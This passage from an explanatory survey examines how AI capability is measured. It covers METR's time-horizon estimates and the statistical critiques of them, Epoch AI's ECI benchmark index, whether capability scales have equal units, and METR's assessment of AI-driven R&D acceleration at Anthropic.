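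The paper estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For 80% horizons the estimate was 204 days, so the choice of success rate made almost no difference to the trend. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line and projected that it would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also noted that o3 was above the line, which suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024.

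In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly but significantly worse on the original tasks under Inspect, which suggests that the change of framework affected their scores.

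The new suite changed the estimates for older models as well as recent ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones make the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that calculation reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

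The next table shows how the readings and their uncertainty grew. The first five rows are from the release METR published in January, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 |
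| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap for most of their length. Estimates for different models share some of their errors, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more certain than this overlap suggests. METR's note still advises against treating a lead of 10% or 20% as meaningful.

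### Why the suite ran out of room

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite had too few tasks that were hard for it. To find where a curve crosses 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

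For example, suppose a suite's longest tasks are 20 eight-hour tasks and b is 0.6. If a system solves 12 of them, the curve crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If it solves 15, the crossing moves to about 28 hours, so three more successes more than double the horizon.

The slope also matters more here. With 15 successes and a b of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the horizon would be about 54 hours. No task in this suite takes more than eight hours, so the data would contain no direct evidence about success at 28 or 54 hours. The interval also extends further above the estimate than below it, because the shorter tasks rule out only a very low horizon.

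On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. Such a measurement was good evidence that a model had passed most of the suite, but gave little indication of how far the model's abilities extended beyond those tasks.

The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Suppose METR wants two successful human timings of a 40-hour task. If half of all attempts fail, as in the original paper, it will need four attempts on average, or 160 hours of skilled work if each lasts 40 hours. Sixteen such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is a general problem, because benchmarks become more expensive to create as AI improves.

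METR has therefore often relied on estimates. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, only five had human timings. Developing the tasks is also slow, because designers have to describe days of work completely in advance, find a way for software to score the result, and remove any shortcuts.

Very long tasks may also not be single tasks. Cotra points out that several people cannot usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can often split a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time. If a project is really a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each, its total length overstates its difficulty. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

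### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

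Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article gives no confidence interval, so the figure of around 40 hours is best treated as a rough estimate. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours, but part of the difference could come from the change of task suite.

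Faisal puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when the doubling time is seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's figure, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months. Four months is close to METR's January estimate for the period since 2023.

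Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard the pace was to predict. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one working week. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and errors in them could distort the trend as well as individual horizon measurements. If the measured horizon rises from 10 hours to 40 in 7.2 months, it appears to double every 3.6 months. But if the 10-hour tasks have accurate times and the "40-hour" tasks really take people 20 hours, the horizon has doubled only once, and the true doubling time is 7.2 months. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too low, progress has been faster than the chart shows. An error that changed all the times by the same proportion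 would leave the doubling time unchanged, but METR has been least able to time the longest tasks.

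## Does a longer time horizon mean a more capable system?

On METR's software tasks, a system with a longer time horizon is usually more capable. The size of the difference is much harder to determine, because the horizon is measured in human working time, and tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this relationship by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

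They call METR's method an example of "capability anchoring", because it takes an ability with no natural unit and expresses it in one that people already understand. They judge whether such a measure is valid by asking five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent the real tasks that people care about?
2. Do one ability per system and one difficulty per task describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and are the times accurate?
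4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Does the same increase in human time add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and test the last two. Many other critics have focused on the first three.

### From human time to difficulty

METR's standard method fits a separate slope to each system's curve, so failures on short tasks can lengthen a system's measured horizon. In a review of METR's modelling choices (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

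One remedy is to give every system's curve the same slope. Among the curves Barry compared, this version best predicted results left out of the fitting. With a shared slope, a system's horizon depends only on its total score, weighted so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate. A better result therefore can't shorten the horizon.

It also follows that the horizon contains no more information about a system than its score does. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) made a similar point by reproducing METR's exponential trend using only each system's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and an assumed slope. METR's contribution is to convert a score into a length of human work. According to a comment on the post, a rise in score from about 70% for GPT-5 to 75% for Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the horizon, so whether that was a large gain depends on the conversion.

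Nguyen and Fithian used the shared slope as their baseline, then dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Their first model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t)

The symbols are the same as in METR's curve, with a as the system's ability, but all the systems now share the slope b. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can flatten out but never turns downwards. Barry had also tried splines, but used a separate one for each system. Because the systems now share f, the results of all 26 help determine its shape.

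Their second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is the value of f for its length, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. This makes it a kind of Rasch model in which a task's length in human time helps predict its difficulty.

The second model also accounts for how a system's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. According to the baseline, independent attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, they did so in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

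To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted all five. They kept each family within one group because fitting a model to some tasks in a family would make the others too easy to predict.

Both new models scored better on average than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence by itself. The three curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the new models give little reason to revise the latest horizons.

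### Equal multiples, unequal gains

On the fitted curve, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.06 within the flat range and by 0.6 above it. A system with a 3-minute horizon would succeed at 45% of 30-minute tasks, so it would need only a small improvement to reach a 30-minute horizon. A system with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at only 12% of 5-hour tasks, so it would need a much larger improvement to reach a 5-hour horizon. Both systems would move up by the same distance on METR's chart.

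Horizons in the flat range are also hard to measure, because a small change in estimated ability produces a large change in the horizon. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in these data. If it levels off between, say, 40 and 200 hours, horizons could rise sharply after a modest gain in ability, while if it rises more steeply, real progress would look slow. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on a straight-line model would not detect such a change.

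METR's chart is less distorted than this might suggest. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities from their second model, without converting them to human times, and shifted and stretched the scale to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The results were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Many measures would correlate strongly across systems this different, but this match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and the second model's horizons.

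The explanation is in how each model converts ability to time. In the straight-line model, the logarithm of the horizon is the system's ability divided by the slope, a/b. In the second model, the analyst must also apply the inverse of f to a/b to find the corresponding human time. Leaving out that step gives a/b again, so the results match if the two models' ability estimates agree. They do, because each estimate draws on results from the whole suite, and the flat range covers only part of it. If f had been further from a straight line, the results would not have matched.

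METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on this suite. Equal distances on it represent roughly equal gains in the odds of success, but not necessarily equal gains in capability in any deeper sense. Its labels in minutes are unreliable in the flat range.

### Errors in the human times

All of these models treat the human times as correct. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between one third of and three times the task's true time. When METR's staff estimated a time themselves, 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four.

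Random errors of this size probably make the longest horizons too long, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and projecting back to zero error. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

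In November 2026, ErnestScribbler calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend, taking account of failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and estimated times. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a horizon measured at two hours could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

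An error that grows with task length could still change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the others. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, had already answered this kind of worry in a METR note in January. He pointed out that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at one end would add or remove only one doubling. This argument supports the trend since 2019 well, but it is weaker for recent changes in pace, which depend on a few doublings among the longest tasks. Kwa accepts that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

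### Rival growth curves

Even a well-measured trend can be a poor guide to how capable future systems will be. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits an item response model to METR's results under four assumptions about growth. In the linear version, ability rises at a constant rate, so horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic version has accelerating growth, the power-law version can speed up or slow down, and the saturating version levels off.

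All four fitted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The next table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasts of fully automated coding use the 125-year threshold.

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
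| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

METR replied in the comments that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear curve or a power law close to it. Moss then added the earlier results, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, although a single smooth trend fitted poorly around a visible bend in the data.

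Kwa also warns against long extrapolations in the January note. Kwa accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon. But the data provide little evidence about how quickly growth will accelerate, and changing the assumed acceleration in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can by itself move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

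Moss's linear curve implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The more recent figure, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, just below that range. It slightly favours the accelerating curves, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty for AI. Suppose a system's chances of succeeding at three such tasks are 99%, 80% and 17%. It has an 80% chance on the middle task, but only a 65% chance on one picked at random.

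Moss believed METR was describing the typical task instead of a random one. METR's side replied that its curves use the results from all the tasks at each length, so they already reflect the hard ones, and Moss conceded that this description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems, so it is unclear whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short.

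### The choice of tasks

A horizon can also mislead if the tasks near a system's limit are few or unusual. In the original suite, shash42 counted only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range of the best horizons for most of 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the six tasks that took two to four hours.

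Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. In early 2025, AI companies were cautious about hacking skills because criminals could misuse them. shash42 suspects that this caution explains the failures, which would mean that the time horizon partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy.

The suite's topics are also public, so a developer could buy or generate similar tasks for training and lengthen its model's horizon without making it better at other work. shash42 doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose. Companies have other reasons to train on machine learning and cybersecurity, which are also METR's topics. But a suite that closely matches what companies train for will still overstate progress on other kinds of work.

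METR accepts much of this criticism. Kwa writes that the suite was small because METR preferred quality to quantity, and that the shortage of long tasks had become a problem. Kwa also explains that training is hard to guard against because developers can train on any task that software can score. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on.

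Barry checked for a narrower form of gaming by leaving out the tasks, about 15% of the total, whose text and solutions are public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few long machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and its predecessor never solved.

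Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning problems. Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. The check would catch a company that trained on METR's exact tasks, but not one that trained on many similar ones.

Grouping tasks by length can also hide the difference between work with clear instructions and work that is vague or depends on judgement. Suppose a system succeeds at 60% of well-defined two-hour tasks and 20% of ill-defined ones. If 90% of a suite's two-hour tasks are well defined, the system will succeed at 56% of them, so two hours is within its horizon. In an office where only half the two-hour tasks are well defined, it will succeed at 40%, so two hours is beyond its horizon. Adding more well-defined tasks to the suite would make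 the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Kwa agrees that METR's tasks tend to be better defined than much real work. When Kwa wrote the note, none of the tasks in the suite involved going back and forth with a person, so it was unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean completing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with none.

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The best systems already had time horizons of about a working week, so a long horizon on tasks that software can check is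 weak evidence of how well a system does work that an expert has to judge.

### Other kinds of work

Similar trends in other fields would make the horizon more convincing as a general measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by Kwa and Vincent Cheng, looked for them in nine existing benchmarks. Most published scores are percentages for a whole benchmark, without results for individual tasks. For these, Kwa and Cheng assumed the average slope from METR's own suite and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. When they tested this method on METR's suite, it gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals.

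For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were much shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. Horizons for physical tasks can be even shorter. In a note, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

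The method did not work for questions about videos. Kwa and Cheng could not find how long people take to answer them, so they used the length of the video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a very poor measure of its ability.

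Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so Kwa and Cheng also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which the length of the relevant footage was known. Its success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that length, and the true effect could have been zero. The video results only show that video length predicts AI success poorly, but Nguyen and Fithian cite them as a case where human time predicts it poorly. The two can differ, because a person who can skip through a video may answer a question about an hour of footage in a few minutes.

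The price of a task can be an equally poor guide. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much a job paid. Kwa had expected price to be a reasonable proxy for how long a job would take an engineer, and still doesn't know why it wasn't.

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, argues in a comment published by Transformer that the other benchmarks do not independently support the trend. Many of their human completion times are also guesses, their tasks have similar problems with realism, and leading companies train their models intensively for all of them. Kwa and Cheng had acknowledged related problems. They expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on. They also thought benchmark designers might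 favour fields where they expected rapid progress.

The similar doubling times are therefore better evidence about tasks that software can score than about work in general. Kwa and Cheng note that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues studied a broader range of economically relevant tasks and found that how long a task takes humans only weakly predicted AI success.

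## Can many benchmarks be combined into one score?

The ECI reuses scores from dozens of benchmarks that different groups built for different purposes, so it doesn't need the expensive timings of human work that the time horizon requires. Like the time horizon, it treats the capability boundary as a threshold on a single scale of difficulty, but it derives that scale from the pattern of scores instead of from how long tasks take people. A system's capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark on which it would score 50%.

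### Why benchmarks need joining

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning about sentences. A benchmark also can't separate systems that are all too weak for it. GPT-2 is much more capable than OpenAI's first GPT model, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

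The usable range of scores on a benchmark is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and if 4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will score only about 96%. A single benchmark therefore measures progress over only a limited range of ability, and two systems released years apart may have no informative benchmark in common.

### How the index works

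Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, connect the benchmarks with one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the system's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, while one that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow one.
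- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

If every slope were 1, this would be the Rasch equation applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks.

Suppose systems P and Q have never taken the same benchmark, but a third system, R, has taken both of theirs.

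| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System P | 73% | not tested |
| System Q | not tested | 62% |
| System R | 50% | 27% |

If R's capability is set at 0 and both slopes are, for now, set at 1, then R's score of 50% on benchmark 1 implies a difficulty of 0, and its 27% on benchmark 2 implies a difficulty of 1. P's 73% on benchmark 1 implies a capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, which is 1. Q's 62% on benchmark 2 implies a capability half a unit above that benchmark's difficulty, which is 1.5. Q has a higher capability than P despite its lower percentage because it took the harder test.

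The slopes can change this result. If benchmark 2 has a slope of 2, R's 27% puts its difficulty at 0.5, and Q's 62% puts Q only a quarter of a unit higher, at 0.75, so P is now ahead. R's scores can't determine which slope is right, because each benchmark has two unknowns, difficulty and slope, and R has only one score on each. Scores from more systems tested on both benchmarks would help to determine the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

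The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so WinoGrande's difficulty is fixed at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI made the numbers easier to read for its public index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Judging by those two models, one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

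### Data and fit

The published analysis covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, so about four-fifths are missing. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent setup. Others come from outside sources, where the harness often differs from model to model.

Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures come from the same scores used in the fit, so they measure how well one number summarises known results, which is easier than predicting new ones. The fit also makes consistent errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark,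 and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

METR's time horizons offer a more demanding check because they were not part of the index. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Scores on GPQA-Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The fitted line is:

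horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's original estimate of 138 and its revised estimate of 214. The agreement is good evidence that the two measures rank systems similarly. It is weaker evidence for more precise claims, because both measures rise with release date, and any two measures of progress over the same years would agree to some extent.

The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points. By the formula above, that increase multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year. At that pace, the best score on a benchmark with a slope of 5 would rise from 5% to 95% in about two years, which is why benchmarks saturate.

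### The top of the scale

Combining benchmarks extends the scale, but the positions of the newest and hardest ones on it are uncertain. Few models have done well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower end of the S-curve, where small differences in score produce large differences in estimated difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a slope of 1. If a system answers two correctly, the benchmark's estimated difficulty is 4.6 units above the system's capability, but if it answers only one, the gap is 5.3 units. Near a score of 50%, one question would change the estimate by only 0.02 units.

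Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason. When a later model does unexpectedly well on such a benchmark, the fit has to attribute the result to some mix of a more capable model and an easier benchmark, and the estimates for older models can shift too. The time horizon has a related weakness at the top of its range, which Understanding AI notes in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

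### Averages and other indices

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. The weights are public, and anyone can recompute the average. Testing a new system also leaves the other systems' scores unchanged, whereas new results can change every estimate in a joint fit like the ECI's.

An average is only fair if every system takes the same benchmarks. In the example above, averaging the available scores would ignore how hard their tests were and put P ahead of Q. Replacing a saturated benchmark also changes the average. A system that scores 95% on one benchmark and 55% on another has an average of 75%. If the publisher replaces the first with a harder benchmark on which the system scores 35%, the average drops to 45%, although the system has not changed.

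The ECI also has weights, though they are harder to see. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A collection with many mathematics benchmarks therefore gives mathematics more weight, even if nobody intended this.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the ECI's method within a single benchmark. In each of its 48 tasks, an AI agent gets the code released with a computer science paper, with the paper's main contribution deleted, and has to write a replacement that beats the original. Each of 12 agents tried every task once, so no results are missing. A run passes only if it beats the human code on every metric and every test workload. The FrontierCS Capabilities Index also uses which metrics a run met and by how much its final score beat or missed the human one, which a simple pass rate ignores.

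Each ten-point increase on this index multiplies an agent's odds of success by about 2.7. A task's difficulty is the index value at which an agent passes it half the time, so it marks a capability boundary. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the score of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 58% of its runs. With 48 runs, chance could move that percentage by about 14 points either way, and Mang and colleagues say that their intervals separate only agents far apart on the scale. A ranking also needs a stated budget, because the leader changed when they recalculated the index for different limits on cost per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Opus 5.5 at the largest.

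METR also has an index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues reported alongside the new time horizons in November 2026. Like the ECI, it uses a statistical model instead of a plain average, but its purpose is narrower, since their update concerns abilities relevant to AI research and development.

### Are the units equal?

All of these indices can rank systems. But to show that progress has sped up, an index needs equal units, so that a rise from 140 to 150 represents as much added capability as a rise from 130 to 140. Critics doubt that any of them has such units. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about tests of human abilities. It is unclear, for example, whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same size as the step from 130 to 145.

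In the ECI, the spacing between capability scores depends on the assumed logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as about one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. If the curve were instead a straight line from 0% to 100%, the second rise would count for less than a third as much as the first. Ho and colleagues found that the two shapes fit the data almost equally well, with an R² of 0.868 for a straight line with flat ends and 0.864 for the logistic.

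The choice of benchmarks may create a second distortion. Designers build new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. If the collection is weighted towards what new models do best, their scores will rise faster even if their other abilities don't improve any faster. The fit can distinguish better models from steeper benchmarks only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

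A short example shows how much the spacing between scores matters. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Suppose the best score is 130, then 136 a year later and 150 a year after that. The table converts these scores to two other scales that preserve their order.

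| Scale | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 130 | 136 | 150 | 2.3 |
| log₂(score − 125.5) | 2.17 | 3.39 | 4.61 | 1.0 |
| Quantity that doubles every 4.5 points | 10 | 25 | 218 | 13 |

Progress becomes more than twice as fast on the first scale, stays steady on the second and becomes extremely fast on the third. We can't tell from the scores alone which scale is right.

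The second scale is contrived, since the number 125.5 serves only to cancel the acceleration. On that scale, a rise from 126 to 127 would be a bigger advance than a rise from 130 to 136, which a defender of the ECI can fairly question. The third scale is not contrived, because its doubling rate is close to the one that Ho and colleagues' formula implies for time horizons, so it resembles METR's chart with the vertical axis in minutes. But treating minutes as equal units of capability also has an odd consequence. METR's revised figures put the horizon at 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so that one release would count as a greater advance than all earlier progress combined.

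### Replies to the objection

The choice of curve affects small gaps more than the overall pattern of scores. Replacing each model's ECI score with its rank discards the spacing between models, and the ranks still correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. But under ranks, a developer that releases ten small upgrades instead of one large one will appear to make faster progress.

Defenders can also check several measures for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight growth curves to each measure's earlier results and tested how well they predicted the later ones. It repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, so that frequent releases wouldn't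 look like faster progress.

Progress on the first three measures sped up. A pair of straight lines described it best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. It also allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

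This makes it unlikely that the acceleration is an artifact of how the ECI is calculated. The three measures that show acceleration could still share a distortion, because they concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Even if the units are equal, progress can easily seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results and tested whether they could detect acceleration. They usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but when the simulated pace was constant, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that the pace rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

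Some comparisons of speed don't need equal units. If one developer takes a year to go from 140 to 150 and another later takes six months, the second was faster over that range on any scale that keeps the same order. Equal units are needed to compare progress over different ranges, as any claim that the frontier is accelerating must do.

### Judging acceleration at Anthropic

This question had practical consequences in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public case relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

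METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. The whole acceleration could be an artefact of the scale, but only if a point in the upper range represented about half as much capability as a point in the lower range, which would be a large distortion.

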